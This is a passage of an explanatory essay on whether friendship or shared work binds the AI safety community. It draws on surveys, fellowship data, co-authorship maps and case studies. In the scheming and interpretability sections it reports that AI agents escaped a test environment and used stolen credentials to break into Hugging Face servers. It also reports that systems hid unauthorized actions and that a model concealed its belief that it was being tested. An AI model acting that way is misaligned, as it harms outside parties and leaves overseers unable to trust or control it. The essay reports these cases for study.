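| Often | 12 |
| Sometimes | 12 |
| Rarely | 7 |
| Never | 3 |

Of the 36 respondents, 26 (72%) felt lonely at least sometimes. The sample is tiny, and the organiser acknowledged having no training in social science. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI safety is lonelier than other careers. More than half of the respondents did not yet have a job in the field, and looking for work in a small field far from its main centres would make many people feel disconnected.

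Still, the respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs and mentors as bigger obstacles than the lack of company. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how much each had held them back, the lack of well-paid local jobs averaged 3.11 and the lack of mentors 3.03, compared with 2.33 for the lack of strong local networks and 2.06 for the lack of collaborators. A large circle of friends nearby was probably not what kept these people interested in AI safety, and an interest in the work is a more likely explanation. But people who needed friends to keep going may have given up before anyone could survey them.

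Habryka wrote that many of the researchers he had once thought promising now wanted to stay away from Berkeley's social scene, and that some had found it easier to think after moving away from it. If they carried on with their research, as he implies, they stayed committed to the work after losing their attachment to the scene.

The field looks different in its research papers than at its parties and group houses. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps who wrote with whom in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Universities were the most central institutions, while the leading AI companies were surprisingly insular. A few researchers with several affiliations connected the rest, and many of them had moved between universities and companies. The students think AI safety looks less like a unified field than a trading zone, where different kinds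 of institutions exchange ideas.

Co-authorship is a poor measure of friendship, since close friends may never write a paper together and a doctoral student may write several with a supervisor they dislike. But if friendships in Berkeley were all that connected the field, universities would probably not be at the centre of the network. The students were still asking for help checking their data, so the details may change.

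The mix of people may have changed too. One reader who replied to Transformer called much of Ford's criticism a few years out of date. The reader said that training programmes used to recruit mainly among rationalists and effective altruists because, before ChatGPT, most interested people belonged to those groups. Most programmes now look for outsiders, and one, BlueDot Impact, advertises on LinkedIn. Someone who joins through a LinkedIn advertisement probably has no friends in the field at first, but may well have some a year later, particularly if they move to Berkeley.

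## Has shared research replaced friendship as the main bond?

Researchers increasingly enter AI safety through courses, fellowships and jobs, so two people in the field are now more likely to know each other through work than through a shared social circle. But these programmes are also good places to make friends, and nothing published shows that newcomers end up with fewer friends in the field than earlier members had. Shared research has probably become the main bond for many newer researchers, but it's much less clear that it has replaced friendship among those who have been in the field longer.

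### Jobs and fellowships

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025, though the count is rough. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Either nearly everyone in the field has taken a BlueDot course or the two figures are based on different definitions of the field.

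Growth on this scale changes a social network even if nobody loses a friend. Suppose each person in a field of 40 has 10 friends in it, or about a quarter of the others. If the field grows to 1,000 people and each still has 10 friends in it, those friends make up about 1% of the others. The friendships may matter as much as ever, but two people who end up on the same project will usually start as strangers.

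Transformer reports that the work has also shifted towards AI companies and non-profits, because they have more money than universities and can move faster. Governments have their own institutes too, including the UK's AI Security Institute. But universities still employ many researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or AI ethics, and 70.9% were in academia. The survey recruited mainly through one conference, so it may have over-represented academics, and some of the ethicists would not see themselves as part of the AI safety community. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) found no reliable estimate of how many people work in each kind of institution.

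Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, which may be about twice as many as worked full time in the whole field a year earlier. Fewer than that will join the field, since some people do several fellowships and others never get a job in it. Even so, people who came through a formal programme could soon outnumber everyone else in the field.

MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, pairs early-career researchers with mentors for about three months. In summer 2022 it accepted a third of its applicants. For summer 2026 it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for the last five main cohorts. Both belong to an unsigned set of analyses of the programme's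 data. MATS now runs three fellowships a year.

MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. By its own figures, about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organisations or research teams, including the evaluation company Apollo Research. Its mentors come from AI companies, non-profits and the UK's AI Security Institute, so a fellow can get to know people at several possible employers.

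These figures don't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that MATS's alumni survey had a 46% response rate and no comparison group. It also notes that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Being willing to do research without pay suggests commitment to the work, although some of these alumni may have been thinking of their careers.

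### What gets people in

If entry depended mostly on friendship, well-connected applicants should have a large advantage. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* partly tests this. Mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Part of this gap is because people whom MATS rejected early often hadn't supplied any references. Among applicants with at least one reference, mentors shortlisted 19.6% of those with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 8.9% of the rest.

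A referee in the field is therefore an advantage, or at least a sign of one. But someone with such a referee has often worked in AI safety already, and mentors might value that experience regardless of who vouched for it. Also, 140 of the 189 shortlisted people had no referee at an AI safety organisation.

MATS scored applicants to its empirical research track, giving 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical ability and 15% to soft skills. This left less room for likeability than in decisions about who could use Lightcone's office. But mentors made the final choice, and they may have preferred applicants they expected to enjoy working with.

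MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 3.8% of the fifth of applicants who agreed least with the reference ranking, and 15.1% of the fifth who agreed most. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had done before barely predicted shortlisting. Given a random shortlisted applicant and a random rejected one, using that number to pick out the shortlisted one would work about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

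Selecting people who agree about the risks probably increases task cohesion, since they start with similar ideas about what the task is. It could also make their errors more alike, even if they never become friends. (The link with agreement isn't necessarily causal. Applicants who know which risks the field takes most seriously may also know more about its research.)

Personal connections matter more for jobs outside research. Zurek writes that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the community, but that programme managers and similar staff need to understand the field. Most fellowships select for research skills, so generalists have few formal ways to gain that understanding. Zurek thinks their most promising route to a job is through people they know.

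### How people arrive

The best data on what draws people in is from 2023. Asya Bergal, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, describes a survey by Coefficient Giving, where she works. It asked people to name, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers:

| Influence | Share of 329 respondents |
|---|---|
| University group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
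| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 5% |
| MATS | 2% |

Coefficient Giving chose the respondents, and some of them worked on catastrophic risks other than AI. MATS was less than two years old at the time, so fellowships would probably rank much higher if someone repeated the survey today. The most common answer is hard to interpret because a university group gives people both arguments and friends.

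Bergal also collected several people's accounts of how they got into the field. Marius Hobbhahn was given a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in machine learning to prepare for safety work and did MATS in 2023. He then started Apollo Research because he thought nobody was testing AI systems for a kind of deception that worried him. Another researcher, Adam, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society, thought the people were extremely cool, and made most of his close friends there. He later did MATS at the non-profit Redwood Research and stayed on.

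Both people did MATS and then took a job at an AI safety organisation, so their careers would look much the same on a CV. Friendship seems to have mattered much more in Adam's case, but counting fellowships and jobs would not show this difference.

There seems to be no figure from 2025 or 2026 for the share of people in AI safety who identify as effective altruists or rationalists. Every researcher interviewed for the older *How to become an AI safety researcher* was at least familiar with one of the two communities, and most were active in one. The field was much smaller at the time.

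A count would also depend on whom it included. One effective altruist recently argued that nearly everyone doing top-tier work in AI safety shares the movement's values, whether or not they accept the label. A critic replied that this is unsurprising if "top-tier work" means the kind that effective altruists recommend to each other. Surveys of Redwood Research and of the safety staff at a large AI company could both be accurate and still give very different answers.

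### Friends made at work

Training programmes help people make friends as well as start careers. ARENA runs a five-week technical course at a shared office in London, and 26 people completed it in summer 2026. When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 mentioned technical skills and 12 mentioned personal connections in the field. Participants often said they had learnt the most about AI safety over lunch and dinner, and one enjoyed "making friends with random people outside ARENA".

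ARENA's accommodation was 40 minutes from the office, and several people thought that living closer would have helped the group bond. The organisers surveyed participants themselves on the last day, when enthusiasm was probably highest. The survey shows that people liked each other's company, but they may not have kept in touch.

MATS gives its fellows housing and meals, and about three-quarters of them continue for another 6 to 12 months. That gives them longer to get to know each other than the classmates in Leana's experiment had. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people said the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 24 credited professional connections and 21 credited a reference from their mentor. The connections and references come from working relationships, but some of these have probably become friendships too.

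A rise in work ties is little evidence about whether social ties have declined, because the same two people can have both. Two fellows who share a desk in June may share a flat by December, which makes their tie multiplex (both professional and social). Unlike housemates who later decide to work together, they saw each other's work before they became close. That might make it easier for them to be honest about the work later, though nobody seems to have tested this in AI safety.

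### What co-authorship can show

Co-authorship is the easiest work tie to count. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote with whom in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Shared work could explain this pattern, but so could friendship, since friends often study the same problems.

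Roytburg and Miller also counted 9,634 authors who had written about safety but not ethics, while 80,000 Hours counted about a thousand people working full time on risks from advanced AI. The definitions differ, and Roytburg and Miller's count includes anyone who contributed to a single paper. Only 22% of authors in the whole dataset had written more than one of the papers. Many people who publish on AI safety may therefore have little to do with the community's social life, or even with its later research.

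The map leaves out preprints and forum posts, where researchers in the community publish much of their work. Like the smaller map of 200 papers, it shows joint work, not friendship. A paper with 20 authors links 190 pairs of people, and some of those pairs may never have spoken to each other.

### Measuring the two bonds

A questionnaire could measure task and social cohesion separately. The best-known is the Group Environment Questionnaire, which Albert Carron, Neil Widmeyer and Lawrence Brawley published in 1985 for sports teams. Members rate how much they agree with 18 statements, nine about the group's task and nine about its social life. Some statements concern the member's own feelings, such as whether some of their best friends are on the team, and others concern how united the team is. Researchers would have to reword it for people who write papers.

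People may find it hard to distinguish the two kinds of cohesion when they answer. MATS (2026) found that mentors' ratings of different qualities in the same fellow mostly rose and fell together. Someone who enjoys their colleagues' company may likewise rate the team highly for commitment to the work.

Network questions avoid some of this problem because they are about particular people. Each person lists their colleagues, friends and housemates in the field, and the researcher counts how many kinds of tie connect each pair. A simple multiplexity score is the share of connected pairs that have more than one kind of tie.

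Imagine six researchers, who form 15 possible pairs. In the second year, several of them join the same organisation:

| Tie between the pair | Pairs in year one | Pairs in year two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 |
| Colleagues only | 2 | 7 |
| Friends only | 1 | 1 |
| Colleagues and friends | 2 | 3 |
| Colleagues, friends and housemates | 1 | 1 |

In year one, 3 of the 6 connected pairs have more than one kind of tie, so the score is 0.50. In year two, 4 of the 12 do, so the score is 0.33. Friendships rose from 4 to 5, but the score fell because work ties rose much faster, from 5 to 11. AI safety may have changed in the same way. A study should therefore report the number of each kind of tie as well as the score, since readers who saw only the score might conclude that friendship was fading.

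Missing answers would be a serious problem. If 46% of people replied, as in MATS's alumni survey, and did so independently, the researcher would hear from both members of only 21% of pairs. Using one person's answer for the pair would fill some of the gaps, but people don't always agree about whether they are friends. Many might also hesitate to list friends and housemates because those ties can create conflicts of interest in this field.

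To learn which bond keeps people in the field, researchers would need to survey the same people every six months or so and record who had left. If people stay because of friendship, they should be more likely to leave after their friends do, even when their own project is going well. If they stay because of the work, they should be more likely to leave when they stop believing in it, even if their friends stay. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI safety.

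### Different bonds in different places

Without those measurements, the table below is only an informed guess about which bond matters in each type of group. Individual groups will often differ from their type.

| | Low social cohesion | High social cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| High task cohesion | A company team of outside hires; a remote collaboration | A cluster of organisations in a shared office |
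| Low task cohesion | Former students of an online course | A local discussion group |

The best evidence for both bonds comes from shared offices, as described by ARENA's participants and in accounts of life in Berkeley. But the organisations in one building work on different projects, so their staff may share a mission with everyone they eat lunch with but work on the same task with only the few people on their own team.

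A company team of outside hires probably has more task cohesion than friendship, at least at first. But the employer partly decides what the task is. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research before publication, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A researcher who loses faith in the project might still stay for the salary. Government institutes may resemble these teams, but there is even less evidence about them.

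Two people collaborating remotely can care a great deal about a paper without ever meeting, and their bond may end when they finish it. Members of a local discussion group, by contrast, can enjoy each other's company for years without producing anything together. Such a group can also turn into a working group. MATS, for example, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

Work is probably the main bond for researchers who have recently joined a company, a university or a remote project. In the older Bay Area organisations, both bonds seem strong, and the evidence can't show which is stronger. Personal ties probably matter most in the parts of the field with few formal ways in, including grant-making and the generalist jobs. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety, together giving out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. People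 in a group that small could easily all know each other, even if many strangers join the wider field.

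## Have decisions in AI safety suffered from close ties?

There is no well-documented case in which friendship clearly made a decision in AI safety worse. Critics have pointed to several decisions that may have been poor, but shared beliefs, attachment to a method or pressure from an employer explain most of them at least as well as friendship does.

To blame friendship for a bad decision, one would have to show that the decision was poor by some outside standard, that the people who made it were close, and that nothing else explains it equally well. Even the first can be hard to show. *Should there be a community around EA?*, an older critique of effective altruism, notes that members of a group can rarely tell groupthink from justified agreement, and that people usually call agreement groupthink only after a fiasco.

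Poor decisions are common everywhere. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with experts, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt described the field as "just some random group of people" and asked why anyone would expect them to decide well. The field's mistakes are therefore weak evidence that friendship harms decisions, unless close colleagues make more of them than other people do.

### The bet on interpretability

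Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer AI models by tracing their behaviour to particular parts of the network. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks it has had more support than it earned. In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that support for the field should depend on its track record, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

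They described a poor record. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that a model relies on, but in 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they replaced parts of the model with random numbers. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a large language model that handled one task, but their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

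The most damaging evidence concerned sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to break a network's internal activity into simpler pieces. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' messages. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the same internal activity and need little compute, so the team put basic research on autoencoders aside for the time being. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried several other uses that looked promising at first, and found that simple methods did about as well.

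(In one version of their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability itself. That overstates it. In the other version they mention only sparse autoencoders.)

Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which is no longer a fair description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

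Still, this tool describes what a model is representing without explaining its mechanisms, so its success does little to vindicate the programme that Hendrycks and Hiscott attacked. And *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the tool can report thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace an explanation back to the activity that caused it.

Whether interpretability was overfunded also depends on what else the money could have bought. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't estimate this, and they favour a rival approach that they use themselves.

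Nick Cammarata, who did some of the field's early work, thinks the field made a large mistake, but a different one. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image model in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. Researchers took this and other early results as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together, so many of them thought they needed sparse autoencoders to separate the ideas. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah misread the example, that it was the only one he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another. He attributes much of the other evidence to flaws in the design of an early image model and to weak tools for studying it.

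Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one modern language model have one main function. He calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that clearly stands to benefit from encouraging results. If he is right, much of the field spent years on a detour because it misread its early evidence. That would be a very serious shared error, but friendship needn't have contributed to it.

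The evidence that close ties drove the funding is thin. People do move between the funders and Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes making this move after almost seven years at the funder. This shows that the two staffs know each other, but not that one deferred to the other. At least one of the funder's researchers, Ajeya Cotra, was openly sceptical of mechanistic interpretability. She said in *Big Picture AI Safety* that there was "no traction" on it and that more work should go into testing models from the outside.

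Interpretability could also have become popular for many other reasons. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves suggest that it appeals to mathematically minded people who want a complete explanation. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that researchers were most excited about interpretability and evaluations. They suspected that this was because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. Two academics quoted in Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, give simpler reasons: there is "free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

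### Changing course

The people who had invested most in interpretability also changed their minds about it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety, and was using practical tests to measure progress. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In his talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the first influence he described was work by Anthropic's interpretability team on whether a Claude model knew it was being tested.

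Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim to fully understand how networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss problems, and models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating.

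A defender of the field could reasonably say that researchers who liked sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still made good decisions, because they tested the method against simple alternatives and published the unfavorable results. In the experiment by Thompson and colleagues, by contrast, friends who felt slighted committed more to a failing course of action. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results had fooled them at first. The advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a good simple method for comparison.

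By May 2026 Kantamneni was at Anthropic, as one of the lead researchers on the tool that turns internal activity into text. Publishing evidence against a popular method evidently didn't make him unwelcome at the company whose leaders had supposedly made it popular. But he is only one person, and people who lost out on jobs because of their criticism would be harder to find.

Changing course doesn't show that the original decision was sensible, or that the change came soon enough. Hendrycks says he had been pointing out the limitations for years. The change could also be another fashion. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers must beat simple methods on practical tasks, they will abandon work that would have led to real understanding. DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams may have reached the same conclusion because it was right, or because they read each other's work.

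Friendship is therefore a weak explanation for the bet on interpretability. Attachment to a method is better supported, since some of the researchers describe it themselves. But good tests seem to have overcome that attachment, at least for sparse autoencoders.

### Reading signs of scheming

AI researchers call a model scheming if it pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A 2025 paper, which Transformer quotes at length, compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers believed their animals were using language, while critics thought the apes were mostly imitating their trainers.

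The paper argues that people who worry about powerful AI may be too ready to see rogue behaviour. It adds that most claims of such behaviour come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects very capable AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. The paper calls for stricter research because it takes the danger of scheming seriously.

Most of this argument would still apply if the researchers disliked each other. Someone who fears rogue AI could over-interpret an ambiguous result while working alone. The close community makes this worse mainly because the colleagues who check the result share the same fear, and colleagues who are not friends could share it just as much. On this account, the problem is shared belief in the mission, which is closer to task cohesion than to friendship.

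Later events make it harder to argue that researchers had imagined the problem. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

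But these incidents don't settle the critics' main question, which was how to interpret what models do. An agent that breaks into a server to finish its task has done something dangerous but may have no hidden goal. Covering up a forbidden action is closer to scheming. The researchers who worried were right that models would misbehave seriously, though they may still have been wrong about why some earlier models behaved as they did.

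Employers can bias the evidence in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its drawbacks. A reader who compares papers from worried researchers with papers from AI companies may therefore be comparing two biased samples.

### Grants and jobs for people already known

The people involved in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI were certainly close, and some of them shared a house, but it's much less clear that the grant was a poor decision.

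Five of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, since competition between them may bring dangerous AI sooner and encourage them to cut corners. One expert thought OpenAI might have been good on balance, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and got policymakers' attention. Neither view answers the question about the grant, because OpenAI already existed and might have grown just as fast without the grant. The grant also came with a board seat, which someone with the same worries about AI could have wanted without knowing anybody at the company.

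In ordinary hiring, relying on people you know saves time. *Should there be a community around EA?* accepts that trust within a community avoids some burdensome checks, such as whether a person will cheat you. The danger is that people assume the community has already judged someone's work and stop judging it themselves.

Whether this leads to worse hires depends on how much better you know your acquaintances than you could ever know a stranger. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and a recruiter picks the candidate with the highest rating. The expected ability of that person, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

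ρ × m

where ρ is the correlation between the recruiter's ratings and real ability, and m is the expected score of the best of the candidates. For 10 candidates m is about 1.54, and for 100 it is about 2.51.

| Candidates | Correlation between ratings and ability (ρ) | Expected ability of the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 acquaintances | 0.8 | 1.23 |
| 100 strangers | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 100 strangers | 0.5 | 1.25 |
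| 100 strangers | 0.7 | 1.76 |

With these invented figures, ten acquaintances are about as good a pool as a hundred strangers if the correlation (ρ) between the recruiter's ratings of strangers and their ability is 0.5. If a work test raises that to 0.7, the strangers are clearly the better pool. The calculation assumes that acquaintances are no more able on average than strangers, and that the recruiter doesn't overrate people they like. Friendship would do harm by making the second assumption false, which would lower ρ for the people the recruiter thinks they know best.

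Grants can also affect what people are willing to believe. *Should there be a community around EA?* points out that if you or your friends have just received a grant to work on risks from AI, it would be inconvenient to stop believing in those risks. It also notes that some people, such as independent AI safety researchers, have good career prospects inside the community and poor ones outside it. Money matters here as well as friendship, since a researcher with no friends in the field would also find it awkward to decide that their own grant was pointless.

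Personal ties can also damage outsiders' trust even when nobody does anything wrong. Transformer describes a tension between the companies building AI and the people trying to make sure they build it safely. Its sources generally thought people handle this tension in good faith, but close ties between the two sides still look like conflicts of interest. The field's gatekeeping adds to the problem. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

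None of this shows that funders have made bad grants to their friends. To find out, someone would need to ask reviewers who don't know the people involved to score the results of past grants, then compare the grants that involved a personal tie with those that didn't. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### What researchers thought their peers believed

In 2024 the company AE Studio tested whether alignment researchers know what others in their field think, as people in a close community might be expected to. Berg and colleagues asked about 125 researchers, nearly all of them recruited through a post on LessWrong, to rate statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Respondents first gave their own opinion, then predicted what the alignment community as a whole would say.

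| Subject | What respondents thought | What they expected others to think |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Whether advancing AI and aligning it are incompatible | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Whether alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | A lukewarm response |
| Which research directions are most promising | Evaluations and interpretability | Predicted accurately |

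The mistake about AGI resembles Janis's illusion of unanimity, since people believed in a consensus that didn't exist, at least among those who replied. Friendship seems an unlikely cause, because friends who talk honestly should know each other's views better than strangers do. More likely, people who expect AGI soon write about it more, and readers remember them. Only about 40% of the respondents had been involved in the field for two years or more, so many were guessing about people they had probably never met.

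The predictions may also have been better than they look. Respondents predicted the views of the whole community, but Berg and colleagues could compare those predictions only with the respondents' own views. If researchers who expected AGI within five years were too busy to answer surveys, the respondents may have been right about the community.

The survey measured beliefs, not decisions, so any harm is speculative. A researcher who wrongly thought that everyone expected AGI by 2029 might have chosen a rushed project to fit in. The five years end in spring 2029, so it is too early to say whether the majority were right. Respondents also overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much the community values high intelligence, and underestimated how much it values a strong work ethic and the ability to work with others. Recruiters who choose candidates to suit what they think their colleagues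 want might therefore look for the wrong people.

### Visible disagreement

AI safety researchers disagree openly about some very basic questions, which is hard to reconcile with a community that suppresses dissent. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* spoke to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and found more opposition to the standard views than expected:

| Question | One view | The opposite view |
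|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble today's language models? | 7 said roughly yes | 4 said roughly no |
| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a convincing story? | 7 accepted it to some degree | 2 disagreed |
| Will AI progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 thought it likely | 1 thought it unlikely |
| Is it bad to campaign for a pause in AI development? | 3 said yes | 1 supported a pause |

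The numbers don't add up to 17 because not every interview covered every question. The interviewer chose people partly to get a range of opinions, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, so the sample can't show how common each view is.

Eight of the experts called the community too insular, and four thought that too many people adopt the views of a few leaders. One of the four suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. Such deference would look more like sincere agreement than fear of upsetting a friend, and people can defer in this way to leaders they don't know personally.

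A survey of 59 people at a 2026 summit for leaders in the field found even wider disagreement. Their estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033. This spread suggests that they aren't agreeing with each other just to keep the peace.

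They agreed more about priorities, with 43 of the 59 wanting the community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views, recommended memos by prominent members that argued for this priority, and then presented the poll as the view of leaders in the field. An organiser replied that, after the first few memos, attendees' votes had decided which were prominent, and that many people probably answered the poll before reading any.

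The critic's point about invitations is harder to answer. People can give very different numbers and still share the same assumptions, and nobody who thinks the whole subject is a mistake gets invited to a summit on existential risk. But those shared assumptions come from choosing people for their beliefs, and 59 strangers with the same beliefs would probably have produced much the same results.

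### Small groups that went badly wrong

Close ties have done the most obvious damage in a few small groups on the edges of the rationalist community. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people connected to such groups. Brennan is also a rationalist and had personal ties to some interviewees, including former partners and the father of a child's best friend. People agreed to talk because of these connections, but the connections may also have influenced Brennan's conclusions.

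The researchers at Leverage Research, which tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, were very close and made bad decisions by any outside standard. They lived together and mostly socialised and dated within the group, while the organisation took care of their meals, transport and post. Each research group kept its work secret, even from the others. Some researchers came to believe that demons were a real way to influence people's minds, and factions fought each other with occult rituals.

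The leader of another group, Black Lotus, used close ties to counter objections to his behaviour. If someone objected, he would ask several followers to speak to them, but even if most of them agreed with the objection, he would send the one who didn't. The objector would then hear from a friend that they were wrong, and would never learn that the others agreed with them.

But close friends in the same community also lived together without any of this. Young people who believed they were helping to save the world lived in Benton House, the first rationalist group house. One arrived depressed and unemployed, and learned to program there. Even within Leverage, groups with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, worked better than those that spent ten hours at a time analysing each other. Brennan concludes that groups do better when they deal with the outside world and can tell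 whether they are succeeding.

Most of the interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs more than their social lives. The Zizians, a group with links to six violent deaths, held an unusual theory that they should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of a murder connected with the group seems to have had little contact with its leader beyond reading her blog. Isolation probably made such ideas seem more reasonable, since nobody was around to object.

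These cases are a poor guide to AI safety as a whole. Brennan chose groups because something had gone wrong in them, so these cases can't show how often isolated groups of friends turn out fine. Most AI safety researchers also publish their work and deal with people outside their own organisation, even if they live with colleagues. The comparison is more useful for a small team that lives together, keeps its research secret and has no way to tell whether it is making progress.

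### Pressure from an employer

Speaking up at work can have serious consequences for a person even when no friendship is at stake. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

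The three researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the reason he was given concerned how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

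Without the documents, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies need some rules about confidential information, and well-meaning employees can break them. A company could also use those rules as an excuse to get rid of critics.

Neither the researchers nor OpenAI blames friendship. If the researchers are right, the pressure came from their employer, which punished people for doing what a safety team should do. If OpenAI is right, colleagues who don't know what the three shared may still become nervous about talking to outside evaluators. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had already made people less willing to disagree openly. Someone in that position might share their doubts only with a friend on the team.

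## How can colleagues who are friends still decide well?

Friends who work together can improve their decisions mostly by changing how they make them, without becoming less close. In the research Esser reviewed, leadership and procedure predicted groupthink better than cohesion did, both in historical cases and in the laboratory. But most of the experiments measured how groups talk, and few showed that better discussion led to better decisions.

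### Speaking last and writing first

N. Richardson's unpublished 1994 master's thesis is typical. Richardson trained one member of each group to lead it either directively or non-directively, and also compared people who were more and less inclined to conform. Groups with non-directive leaders mentioned more facts, took longer to decide, and reported fewer symptoms of groupthink overall, particularly less self-censorship and mindguarding. But Esser lists no effect on the quality of the decisions.

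Richardson tested about 18 outcomes. Chance alone would make about one of them look significant, so the five effects of leadership probably reflect something real. The findings on self-censorship and mindguarding are the least certain, because the Groupthink Index measures individual symptoms unreliably. Moorhead and Montanari's results partly conflict with Richardson's. In their management game, teams whose leaders promoted a favourite solution discouraged dissent more but also discussed more alternatives. Perhaps people find it easier to argue when they have a definite proposal to respond to.

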